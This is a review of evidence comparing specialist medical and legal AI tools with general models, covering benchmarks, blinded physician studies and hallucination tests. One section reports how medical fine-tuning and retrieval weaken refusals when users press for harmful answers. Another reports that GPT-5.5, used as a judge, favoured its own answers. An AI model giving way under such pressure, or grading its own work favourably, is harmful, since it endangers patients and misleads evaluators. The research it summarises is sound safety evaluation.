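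Newer medical models do better against their base models. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models and found that Google's MedGemma beat Gemma, the general model it is built on, on most benchmarks. For the version with 27 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size), the average win rate against other models rose from 0.461 to 0.502. Even so, general models took the top seven places on the tasks with checkable answers. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern among small models. Medical training improved two of them by about 17% and 20% over their base models, but Qwen3-8B, a general model, had the highest average score. Medical training can therefore improve a model without making it a better choice than a newer general one.

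The benefit also depends on the starting model. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) trained six models on the same medical material. Three gained between 3.3 and 5.3 points on multiple-choice tests, and the other three showed no clear change. Four of the six became much worse at following precise instructions, dropping 17.6 to 31.4 points on a standard test of that skill. That matters because a specialist tool depends on instructions such as "answer only from these passages".

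The quality of the training material probably matters too. In *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (2026), a study of models for African settings, fine-tuning improved performance by 4.9% on maternal health and reduced it by 5.2% on vaccination. Clinicians had curated about a third of the maternal material. The vaccination material contained nothing from experts, and about 89% of it came from web scraping with help from a language model. But the two fields differ in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of data quality.

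Buskila (2026) varied both medical training and retrieval in *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*. Small versions of Gemma and MedGemma answered 1,273 medical exam questions with and without retrieved passages. Gemma scored 46.4% alone and 47.3% with retrieval, while MedGemma scored 53.3% alone and 51.4% with retrieval. Only the effect of medical training was statistically significant. *MedMeta* (2026) found less support for medical training on a different task, writing the conclusion of a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies. Automated judges rated MedGemma above Gemma when both worked from memory, but this advantage disappeared once both had the source material.

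The two results are compatible if the benefit of retrieval depends on whether the retrieved text contains the answer. Buskila's system searched explanations written for a different set of exam questions, whereas the models in *MedMeta* had material directly relevant to the conclusion. Buskila also suggests that such a small model may struggle to use three new passages while working through a case. A company with an excellent corpus and good search may therefore gain little from fine-tuning, unless the model often has to answer without a relevant page.

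### Medical training and harmful requests

Safety training teaches general models to refuse harmful requests, but later training on other material can weaken this behavior. Exam scores do not measure whether a model still refuses the requests it should.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JMedEthicBench* with Japanese conversations in which a user pressed the model over three turns for something that violated the Japan Medical Association's ethical guidelines. Two automated judges scored every reply from 1, the most harmful, to 10, the safest. Two medical models scored lower than the general models they were made from. Qwen3-8B averaged 5.60, while its medically tuned version, II-Medical-8B, averaged 4.50. At 32 billion parameters, the general model averaged 6.40 and the medical one 4.85. Leading commercial models did far better, and two of Anthropic's Claude models stayed above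 9 throughout.

The judges' scores appear sound, since they correlated well (about 0.8) with human scores on a sample of 327 replies. A bigger limitation is that both pairs come from a single developer, so the loss could reflect that developer's methods. Six medical models, including these two, also had low safety scores in English, which suggests Japanese was not the cause. But the English test did not include their base models, so we can't tell from it how much of the weakness came from medical training.

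Ding, Bian and colleagues (2026) provide a counterexample. They made *SafeMed-R1* by training the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on clinician-reviewed medical reasoning and explicit lessons in safety and ethics. Average accuracy on medical exams rose from 77.7% to 79.6%, and unsafe outputs under adversarial testing fell by about 3–5% relative to the original model. These are the developers' own results on a different test, and the improvement is small. But they suggest that medical training need not make a model less safe if the developer includes safety in the training material.

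All these tests involve someone pushing for a harmful answer. The results therefore matter more for public tools, where a distressed or determined patient may keep asking, than for tools that doctors use to check doses.

### Retrieval and safety training

Adding retrieval can make a model's replies less safe, even though the model itself doesn't change. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put more than 5,000 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without passages from Wikipedia. Retrieval sharply increased unsafe replies in eight of them. For Llama-3-8B, the rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and it was still 7.9% when the retrieved passages were harmless. Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely changed, from 0.3% to 0.7% with harmless passages. An, Zhang and Dredze suspect that a request to summarise documents looks unlike the situations in which models learn to refuse. Once a model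 starts answering, it may also add harmful details from what it learned in training.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated the possible causes in *RAG-Safety-Bench* by giving five small open models harmful questions with no documents, with a document containing the answer, with documents on the same topic but without the answer, or with unrelated documents. Every model gave unsafe replies most often when it had the document containing the answer. With documents on the same topic but without the answer, three models gave unsafe replies about as often as they did with no documents, or less often. One did so slightly more often, and Qwen-2.5-7B did so clearly more often. So harmless but relevant text can weaken a model's refusals, as An and colleagues found, but in this newer test it clearly did so in only one of the five models.

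The models behaved most safely when given unrelated documents, partly because they often replied that the documents did not contain the answer. Such replies look like refusals but offer little protection, because the model may comply once the search finds a page that does contain it. A specialist tool that seems cautious in testing could also be declining because its search did not find the answer.

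A medical corpus makes this harder to manage than Wikipedia does. It has to cover overdoses and poisons because doctors need that information, so removing every dangerous page would damage the product. A company would have to check who the user is and filter questions and answers instead. *RAG-Safety-Bench* tests models without such filters, so it offers little guidance on how well that works. It also leaves out the category of medical and legal advice, on the grounds that harm there depends too much on context.

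### What a multiple-choice test leaves out

SaFE-Scale and Buskila's experiment change the evidence or the model and keep nearly everything else the same, so a change in score can be attributed to that change. Multiple-choice questions help because the answers are easy to mark and experts can judge the danger of each option beforehand. The format also limits the errors a model can make. In SaFE-Scale, 62 of the 200 questions had no high-risk option, so a model could not make a high-risk error on them. A free-text answer to the same question could recommend something that no question writer had thought of.

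Multiple-choice tests also don't measure whether a model leaves out a warning, asks about the patient's kidneys or sends someone to hospital. These behaviours affect whether advice is safe, and fine-tuning can change them without changing exam scores. HealthBench grades free-text answers against criteria written by physicians. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used it, all six of their models improved, including the three that had shown no clear gain on multiple-choice tests. Some of the largest gains were in referring emergencies. But free-text tests have their own biases. Part of the overall improvement came from longer answers, and after adjustment for length it remained significant in only four of the six models.

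Even the order of the answer options can affect a model's score. When Warner and colleagues shuffled the options on one small medical benchmark, the accuracy of Grok 4, a frontier model from 2025, varied by 11 percentage points between runs, compared with 2 when the order was fixed. A difference of a few points between two tools on such a test may be no evidence of which gives better advice.

We also cannot predict a finished product's behaviour by adding up the effects of its parts. Retrieval helped Llama-3.1-8B but hurt GPT-5.4, and medical training gave MedGemma an advantage that disappeared when it had the right sources. A product also has its own search, standing instructions and filters, which outsiders usually cannot switch off one at a time. The company that makes the product can, and it could publish the results with and without each part. Wind and colleagues advise hospitals, as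 buyers, to measure dangerous errors on their own cases, and to repeat the measurement after a model upgrade before counting it as a safety improvement.

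## Blinded tests of medical tools against general models

Three outside research groups tested commercial medical tools against general models in 2026, and their results conflict. In one blinded study, physicians who did not know which system had written each answer rated general models above OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. In another study, blinded in the same way, physicians preferred OpenEvidence. The third group measured how much harm an answer could do if a doctor followed it exactly, and specialist tools did best.

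### Higher marks for general models

The study that favoured general models appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, from NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin, compared the two specialist tools with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. According to Dennstädt's *Medicine*, an article for the German technology site Heise, the systems answered 500 exam questions from MedQA, 500 tasks from HealthBench, and 100 questions that doctors had put to NYU Langone's secure version of GPT in their daily work. The team also gave the doctors' questions to Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results.

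| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Doctors' questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

MedQA and HealthBench are the weaker evidence here. Both are public, so their questions may have been in the models' training data. OpenAI built HealthBench, and in the first version of the study an OpenAI model was also its only grader. In the journal's *Peer Review File* (Vishwanath and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer objected to this circularity and to the absence of any physician's judgement. In response, the authors added the doctors' questions and replaced the single grader with a panel of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which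 were themselves being tested. The reviewer was still uneasy and wrote, "We are being played by the tech companies." The authors then agreed to treat the physicians' ratings as their main evidence.

The specialist tools were also at a disadvantage on the public questions because they were tested earlier. OpenEvidence answered them in September 2025 and UpToDate in November, while the general models answered them in February 2026. All the systems answered the doctors' questions in February.

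Twelve physicians rated the answers to those questions, and three of them, chosen at random, scored each answer for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. They often disagreed about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.10 to 0.20, although their scores were usually within a point of each other. But all twelve ranked the general models above the specialist tools, so the overall order is much more reliable than any individual score. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, averaging 2.84, and the paper attributed its weakness to communication rather than knowledge.

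UpToDate Expert AI declined 19% of the questions, while OpenEvidence and the general models declined 1–3%, so its low average may reflect refusals rather than poor answers. If every refusal received the lowest mark, the answers it gave averaged about 3.68 (0.19 × 1 + 0.81 × 3.68 ≈ 3.17), which is about as good as Gemini's. If the average leaves refusals out, its answers were the worst of the six.

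The raters also flagged any answer that contained harmful content or a hallucination. The rates of both flags did not differ significantly between systems, and TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* quotes the researchers as calling the clinical tools "likely safe for routine use". But with only 100 questions, the test could detect only large differences. For example, if one tool gave four harmful answers and another gave one, the difference would not be statistically significant.

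The raters' written comments suggest that the flags missed some dangerous omissions. In 101 notes attached to low scores, raters mentioned a safety-critical omission 12 times for OpenEvidence, 8 times for Google's summary and between 2 and 4 times for each of the other systems. These counts are rough because raters could choose whether to leave a note, and the categories used to sort the notes were devised afterwards.

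### The makers' replies

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology. Spichak reports that it objected to the use of MedQA and HealthBench because of contamination, and accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest. The company says they had asked for access to its API, which lets other software send questions directly to a model, to power an in-house medical AI, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Eric Oermann, a co-author, replied that the team stands by its results and disclosed the relevant interests as the hospital and the journal require.

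The 100 doctors' questions were never public, so the contamination criticism, though fair, doesn't apply to them. The alleged conflict of interest would give the authors a motive, but it would not explain why all twelve blinded physicians arrived at the same ranking.

UpToDate's objections are harder to dismiss. It said that the sample was limited and impossible to reproduce, and that the study lacked a rigorous clinical reference standard. The researchers released their scoring guide and some sample questions, but not the full set. Keeping the rest private stops future models from learning them, but it also prevents anyone else from checking whether the questions suited one kind of system. Ghassemi told Spichak that the result did not surprise her. She also thought that this kind of overall rating favours frontier models because they are more fluent and conversational.

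### Specialists prefer OpenEvidence

Later in June 2026, Feng, Patel and colleagues reported the opposite result in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They took 620 questions that doctors had sent to OpenEvidence in one week of that month and compared its answers with those of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all of which could search the web. 149 practising US physicians rated answers to questions from their own specialties. They saw two identically formatted answers side by side and judged which was better, or whether they were equal, on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness.

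The main measure is the win difference:

(wins − losses) / comparisons

A system that wins 45 comparisons out of 100, loses 20 and ties 35 has a win difference of +25 points. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also led on the other four measures, by 26 to 39 points. Most of the wins were modest, and counting only answers that a physician had called "much better" lowered OpenEvidence's accuracy score to +9.6.

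Longer answers tended to do better, which probably accounts for some of GPT-5.5's poor results, since its answer was the shorter one in 83.4% of its comparisons. But OpenEvidence led on accuracy (+17.2) even when its answer was shorter, so length does not explain its lead. Familiarity does not fully explain it either, because physicians without an OpenEvidence account still gave it +22.6 on accuracy, compared with +33.8 from those with one.

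OpenEvidence had its largest lead, +38.8, on source quality, even though raters in the main analysis saw the text of each answer without its citations. They can only have judged the sources by what the text said about them. A separate group of physicians, who also saw the citations, gave OpenEvidence an even larger lead. This was a secondary analysis because the style of the citations might reveal which system had written the answer.

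OpenEvidence supplied the study's questions, helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the raters. It emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. None of the authors works for the company. They fixed their statistical plan in advance, analysed the results without knowing which system was which, and released the questions, answers and ratings.

With those precautions, the analysis is hard to fault. The low response rate is a concern, but because the answers were blinded, respondents who liked OpenEvidence could favour it only if they recognised its style. The choice of questions seems a bigger problem. Doctors may send OpenEvidence the questions they expect it to answer well, and the company has tuned its product for those users. Feng and colleagues acknowledge both points and say the tuning makes their result unsurprising.

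The physicians were not asked which answer was safer. An answer can be rated more accurate and useful than another even if it omits a rare but dangerous complication.

### NOHARM and the cost of an omission

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) set out to measure potential harm directly in *First, do NOHARM*. The 2026 version of their benchmark has 100 cases based on electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. The team changed details to protect the patients' identities and made ten variants of each case, for instance by adding an old illness that should not affect the advice.

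For each case, physicians reviewed a long list of actions a doctor might take, 4,249 in all. Three physicians then rated each action from 1 to 9. A good answer should recommend actions rated 7 or more and should not recommend those rated 3 or less. Omitting an action rated 9, or recommending one rated 1, could cause severe harm. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it as severe.

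To account for severity, NOHARM gives mild, moderate and severe items weights of 1, 8 and 24. It then calculates two figures. Precision is the weighted share of a tool's recommendations that were appropriate, and recall is the weighted share of the appropriate actions that the tool recommended. The final score, called F1, combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In an invented case, a 72-year-old has a new headache and pain on chewing, which can be signs of an inflamed artery that may cause blindness. The experts want three actions: start steroids today (weight 24), order blood tests (8) and give advice on protecting the bones during steroid treatment (1). They also count adding an antibiotic as a moderate error (8). Tool A orders the blood tests and gives the bone advice but omits the steroids. Tool B starts the steroids and orders the tests, but it omits the bone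 advice and adds the antibiotic.

| Invented example | Precision | Recall | Weighted F1 | F1 if every item counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A, no steroids | 9/9 = 100% | 9/33 = 27% | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Tool B, needless antibiotic | 32/40 = 80% | 32/33 = 97% | 0.88 | 0.67 |

Tool A's recommendations are all correct, and it gets the best score if all items count equally. But a patient treated on its advice may still go blind, and it falls far behind when the items are weighted.

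Wu and colleagues chose these weights because they produced stable rankings, not because of evidence that a severe harm is 24 times as bad for a patient as a mild one. The share of cases with a potentially severe error is easier to interpret because it does not depend on the weights.

That share ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across 20 general and medical models and four specialist tools that use RAG. The specialist tools had the lowest rates, with no significant differences between them. Omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors. A hypothetical adviser that recommended doing nothing made a potentially severe error in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any system tested. This gives a rough idea of the harm universal abstention would do if the doctor had no other source of advice.

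The specialist tools were also steadier. All the systems did worse on the variants, but the specialist tools lost less than the general models.

When Wu and colleagues added an instruction to give complete advice within a word limit, the gap narrowed because the general models improved and the specialist tools got worse. They suggest that the specialist tools already have carefully written standing instructions, which an extra prompt can interfere with. If they are right, part of what a specialist tool gives a doctor is a good prompt, which the user of a general assistant could also write. But the specialist tools as a group still did better than the four best general models under every prompt.

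General models also improved when several of them worked on a case, as long as a strong model did the final review. Models from different companies generally did better than one model checking its own work, probably because they make different mistakes. A hospital could set up this kind of review with general models without buying a specialist corpus, but it would pay for several model calls per question.

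These error rates do not predict how many patients would be hurt. The grading was strict, and an action that an answer implied but did not state often counted as an omission. Many of the missing items concerned counselling and follow-up, which a competent doctor might provide without being told. The cases were outpatient consultations, most of them not urgent, so the results may not apply to a hospital ward.

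Lazarus (2026), in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw in OpenEvidence*, reports that Doximity's tool, Ask, ranked first in a comparison that included OpenEvidence, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, objected that a rigorous study would not let an AI with a perfect memory ask for a re-test, and noted that the work had not been peer reviewed. Wu and colleagues say one company asked to repeat a manual test because it had been updating its system, and they show both results. They also kept 70% of the cases private, and no system showed the pattern they would expect if it had memorised the public ones.

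Nadler's view of the study was not entirely consistent. Nine days before Lazarus's article appeared, OpenEvidence (2026) issued a press release saying that physicians chose its product over all other chatbots combined in an "independent Stanford-Harvard study", apparently NOHARM. The paper does include a trial in which physicians could use any tool they liked, but the tool they chose most often may not give the safest advice.

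### Why the results conflict

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main questions | 100, from a hospital's GPT | 620, from OpenEvidence | 100 consultations, plus 1,000 variants |
| Who judged | 12 physicians | 149 physicians, matched by specialty | Automated grader using physicians' ratings |
| What they judged | Each answer alone, from 1 to 4 | Which of two answers was better | Harm from actions advised or omitted |
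| Access to specialist tools | Browser | API | API, with some browser tests |
| Possible conflict of interest | Company alleges one, authors stand by their disclosures | Company ran the survey and paid raters | Three authors consult for Google or Google DeepMind |
| Better result | General models | OpenEvidence | Specialist tools |

The obvious explanation is that Vishwanath and Feng each took their questions from doctors using one of the competing tools. Vishwanath's doctors, at NYU Langone, had chosen to ask a GPT model, and Feng's had chosen OpenEvidence. People learn what a tool is good at and ask it those kinds of questions. Feng and colleagues also removed requests for translation, documentation and summaries, which a general assistant might handle better.

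This cannot be the whole explanation, because both groups also used questions from HealthBench. In the *Nature Medicine* study, OpenEvidence scored 14 to 25 points below the general models on them. When Feng and colleagues gave 187 HealthBench questions to their physicians, OpenEvidence had an accuracy win difference of +14.1, a smaller lead than on its own users' questions. The systems or the scoring must also have differed.

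The studies also differed in how they sent questions to OpenEvidence. Vishwanath and colleagues typed them into a browser, because the specialist tools had no public API, and used APIs for the general models. Feng and colleagues used APIs for everything, including OpenEvidence, so that answers wouldn't be cut off or lose their formatting when copied. Wu and colleagues tested some clinical products both ways, and the browser version scored lower in every comparison they could make. They ran most of the browser tests earlier, so updates may explain some of the gap. Even so, the *Nature Medicine* study may have understated what OpenEvidence's system could do.

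When a reviewer raised a similar objection, Vishwanath and colleagues replied that layout and length are part of the product. They declined to make the answers uniform, because doing so would hide differences that doctors notice. This is a good argument for a doctor choosing a tool, since they will use the browser version. But it should apply to the general assistants too, and neither study tested the ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini apps that a doctor would use. Both sent questions to the underlying models through an API, with search turned on.

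The systems also changed between the tests. OpenEvidence's HealthBench answers in the *Nature Medicine* study were about nine months older than those in Feng's, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had replaced GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The newer GPT model came last with Feng's physicians, while the older one came second with Vishwanath's. A newer model is unlikely to have worse medical knowledge, so its shorter answers and the different scoring are more plausible reasons for the lower placing.

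The scoring method could shift the results in either direction. HealthBench scores answers against a checklist, so an answer loses credit for each item it misses. A specialist comparing two answers can disregard a missing item that doesn't matter for that question, and can notice an error that no checklist anticipated. Feng and colleagues argue that matching raters to their specialties improved their judgements of accuracy. That is plausible for a question about a rare blood disorder, for example, but both studies changed too many things at once to isolate the effect.

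The studies conflict less on safety than their headlines suggest. The *Nature Medicine* study found no significant difference in harmful content, and Feng and colleagues did not measure harm. Only NOHARM was designed to count harmful omissions as well as harmful advice, and its cases came from neither competitor's users. It is the best of the three for deciding which tool is safer for a doctor seeking advice on a patient. Its result favours specialist tools, although their advantage depends partly on how well the user prompts the general model.

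### When models grade models

An automated judge is a language model that grades other models' answers. Researchers use them because grading by physicians is slow and expensive, but a model may give higher grades to answers that resemble its own. Feng and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 the same pairs of answers that the physicians had seen, with the names removed.

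They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. Gemini's agreement with the physicians averaged 0.467 over the five measures, and Claude's averaged 0.267. GPT-5.5 averaged −0.200, largely because it favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical utility. A panel combining the three judges scored −0.067. With only four systems to rank, a single swap changes tau a lot, so the exact figures matter less than the poor overall agreement.

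This weakens the HealthBench part of the *Nature Medicine* study, which used a panel from the same three companies. But the judges in Feng's experiment generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, and mostly disagreed about the order of the rest. So bias towards general models doesn't fully explain why OpenEvidence did so badly on HealthBench in the earlier study.

NOHARM also uses an automated judge, built from Gemini models, but for a narrower task. Physicians have already decided which actions are good or dangerous, and the judge only identifies which of them an answer recommends. On 1,410 such judgments, its agreement with physicians was 0.804 on a scale where 1 is perfect, slightly higher than the physicians' agreement with one another (0.784). Wu and colleagues got nearly the same agreement when they used a Claude model for part of the grading.

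General models had also helped draft the list of possible actions, which might have favoured general models' answers. Specialist tools won anyway, so this bias cannot have produced the result. A model seems much more trustworthy when it checks an answer against a physician's list than when it picks the better of two answers on its own.

### Whether preference measures safety

Feng's result would be stronger evidence about safety if physicians reliably preferred the safer answer. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with data from a platform where clinicians compare two answers blind. They also rate each answer from −2 to +2 for harmlessness, accuracy and other qualities. The full dataset contains 26,804 preferences from at least 736 clinicians and covers 13 models. OpenEvidence does not appear in the table of results, so the study tests the comparison method,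 not the product.

The most preferred model, GPT-OSS-120B, received a failing score for harmlessness in 18.0% of its ratings. Gemini 2.5 Flash was almost as popular and failed in 7.2%. Llama 3.3 70B failed in only 6.8% but ranked near the bottom in preference. The models did not all answer the same questions, and some got harder cases than others, so these figures don't show how much of the gap is due to the models themselves.

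The ratings within each pair are better evidence, because the same clinician judged both answers to the same question. Elhassan and colleagues had suitable ratings for about 5,000 pairs. Clinicians preferred the less accurate answer in 2.1% of them and the more harmful one in 4.0%. In about another 42%, they rated the two answers equally harmless, so their preference did not indicate which was safer.

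A clinician who has just chosen an answer may also rate it generously to stay consistent, so outright contradictions could be more common than 4.0%.

Elhassan and colleagues also tried to predict the clinicians' choices from different kinds of information. Ratings of accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.551 on a measure where 0 means that the information adds nothing. "Surface" features scored slightly higher, at 0.588, and they conclude that presentation counts for slightly more than safety. However, their surface features include completeness as well as length and clarity. In medicine, completeness often affects safety, as the omissions in NOHARM show. The score for surface features may therefore partly reflect clinicians noticing that an answer covers something important.

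The physicians in Feng's study judged accuracy separately from completeness and utility, so their accuracy result reflects more than a general preference for one answer. It is some evidence that OpenEvidence makes fewer factual mistakes on its users' questions, but much weaker evidence that it avoids rare, severe errors. A comparison records only which answer was judged better, so two answers that both have a serious omission can be rated a tie.

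### Newer models and the makers' own scores

OpenEvidence ran its own comparison when it introduced Darwin and three other models in September 2026. Darwin answered all 660 MedQA questions correctly, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, which is two questions fewer, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.1%. OpenEvidence had criticised Vishwanath and colleagues for using MedQA, and its objection about contamination applies equally to its own result.

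Darwin also beat the three general models on NOHARM, HealthBench Professional and another medical benchmark, MedXpertQA. The NOHARM result is the most relevant to safety. But Darwin is a research preview that only institutional partners and researchers can use. Doctors on the platform get Osler by default, which answers in under five seconds. They can also choose Sackett or Snow, which are slower and search in several rounds. TechTarget gives no benchmark scores for these three models.

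OpenEvidence also said that benchmarks test a model working alone, whereas doctors use its tools to support their own judgement, and that an answer is good if it helps a physician make a better decision. It named Feng and colleagues' study as the standard for judging clinical tools. But that study recorded which answers physicians preferred and did not observe them making decisions. It was also a preprint, like the NOHARM paper that Nadler had criticised for lacking peer review.

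Other makers now advertise their scores too, including the medical news and reference company Medscape, which publicised strong results on "NOHARM v2" and HealthBench Professional in November 2026. As more companies compete on the same benchmark, they have more reason to tune their products to it, even without seeing the private cases. For example, a tool could learn to list every conceivable test and follow-up step, which would avoid omissions but make its answers too long for a busy doctor to finish. Wu and colleagues checked for this by penalising very long answers and found that the ranking hardly changed, but the systems they tested came from makers who had had little time to adapt to the benchmark.

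## Tests of legal research tools against general models

Legal research companies had made similar claims before Wolters Kluwer said that a closed corpus eliminates hallucination. In 2023 Casetext, now owned by Thomson Reuters, said that its tool CoCounsel “does not make up facts”. LexisNexis promised “100% hallucination-free linked legal citations”, and in February 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG reduced hallucinations in Westlaw's AI tool “to nearly zero”. None of these companies had published clear evidence for their claims.

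The companies also meant different things by "hallucination". One Thomson Reuters executive appeared to mean only an invented case or statute, while in a company press release the word covered any answer that sounds plausible but is completely false. LexisNexis's promise could be true only if it meant that every link led to a real document, whatever that document said. Even that is doubtful, because a 2024 report described the tool citing cases from 2025.

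### The Stanford study

Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested the claims with 202 questions in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025; preprint 2024). They preregistered the questions before running them, so they couldn't choose them based on how the tools did. Eighty were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams. Another 70 concerned law that had changed or that differs between courts, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The last 22 had a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached a solar panel.

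An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. Suppose a tool is asked whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. Answering "yes" and citing *Obergefell v. Hodges* is accurate, but citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, makes the answer a hallucination even though the conclusion is right. A "yes" with no citation counts as incomplete, as does a refusal to answer.

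| System | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |
| GPT-4, no search | 49% | 8% | 43% |

With 202 questions, the margin of error on each hallucination rate is about five to seven points. Lexis+ AI was clearly better than GPT-4. Westlaw's tool hallucinated less often than GPT-4 but was accurate less often, because it left more questions without a usable answer. Excluding incomplete answers, the hallucination rate was about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw's tool and 47% for GPT-4.

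The test put GPT-4 at a disadvantage. It had no database and was instructed to cite case law and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which discourages abstention. A careful user might have seen fewer hallucinations. Later writers also sometimes make the specialist tools' advantage look bigger than it was. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) contrasts their hallucination rates of 17–33% with a rate of at least 58% for general models, but the 58% comes from an earlier study that used different questions.

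Westlaw's tool was also at a disadvantage because its answers were longer. They averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more chances to include at least one false statement. This disadvantage comes partly from scoring whole answers, although a lawyer does have to check each extra statement.

### A real citation for an overturned rule

One of Lexis+ AI's errors shows why the definition had to include unsupported citations. According to the tool's answer, if a driver can't produce identification, police may make a limited search of places in the car where a wallet might be hidden. The answer attributed this rule to a California case, *Arturo D.*, and cited another, *People v. Lopez*. Both cases are real and the link works, so a lawyer who checked only that *Lopez* existed would have missed the error. But *Lopez* overturned *Arturo D.*, so the cited case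 contradicts the answer.

Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled or reversed case without giving a citation. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool wrote its answer first and added citations afterwards, leaving out any case with a KeyCite red flag. If they are right, a filter meant to protect readers left the bad law in the answer and removed the citation that would have warned them about it.

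The tools listed the documents they had retrieved, so the researchers could often see where an answer went wrong. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of those from Westlaw's tool. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of the Westlaw tool's hallucinations. For example, it said the Supreme Court had established in *Robers v. United States* that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the loan money, when the Court held the opposite. Westlaw's tool appears to have run on GPT-4, so a good part of its errors probably came from the base model, and a stronger model would have helped it more than it would have helped Lexis+ AI.

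### The objections and the retest

Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to Westlaw's AI tool, so the first version of the study tested Ask Practical Law AI instead. That product searches articles on legal practice but not cases and statutes. Thomson Reuters objected that it was the wrong product for the questions, and then gave the researchers access to Westlaw's tool. They ran the same questions through it in late May 2024. It was accurate about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, which supports the objection, but it also hallucinated nearly twice as often.

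After the tests, LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool. The company said "our promise is not perfection" and promised only that the linked citations were free of hallucination. This again uses "hallucination" in the narrow sense, which would not cover the *Lopez* answer.

Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, which may be harder than a lawyer's usual ones, and they say that their error rates are not estimates for everyday use. They wanted to know whether RAG had solved the problem, and an error in one answer out of six shows that it had not.

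The products the study tested are now out of date. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study predates both Protégé, which LexisNexis released in January 2025, and the current CoCounsel, released that August. The marketing has also changed. Thomson Reuters' *Beyond chatbots* makes the more modest claim that Westlaw and Practical Law content reduces the risk of hallucination.

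### The Vals report

By July 2025, when the next large comparison took place, ChatGPT searched the web by default. *VLAIR* (2025), by Vals AI, an American business that evaluates AI products, compares it with Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, three specialist tools from smaller companies. Law firms including Reed Smith and Paul Hastings supplied 200 questions typical of their work, with reference answers. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions without generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians then graded each answer blind.

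The specialist tools averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT. They averaged six points more than ChatGPT for authoritativeness, which measures whether an answer cites relevant sources that are still valid. Accuracy counted for 50% of the overall score, authoritativeness for 40% and presentation for 10%. Counsel Stack scored 78% overall, Alexi 77%, Midpage 76% and ChatGPT 74%, according to *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*. The specialist tools therefore averaged three points more than ChatGPT overall, and about 2.4 of those points came from authoritativeness (0.40 × 6). The lawyers scored 69%, partly because their short answers left out points that the reference answers included.

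Graders gave each answer up to three points for accuracy, and an answer could earn one point despite errors serious enough to cast doubt on all of it. A score of 80% therefore doesn't mean that 80% of the answers were right, and it can't be compared with Lexis+ AI's 65% in the Stanford study. A wrong answer and no answer both earned zero, so guessing could raise a score but not lower it. ChatGPT said eight times that it couldn't find the right document, but it still answered from memory and earned some partial credit. Midpage also failed to find documents eight times, and Alexi twice. Counsel Stack and Midpage returned nothing on another seven questions because of technical faults.

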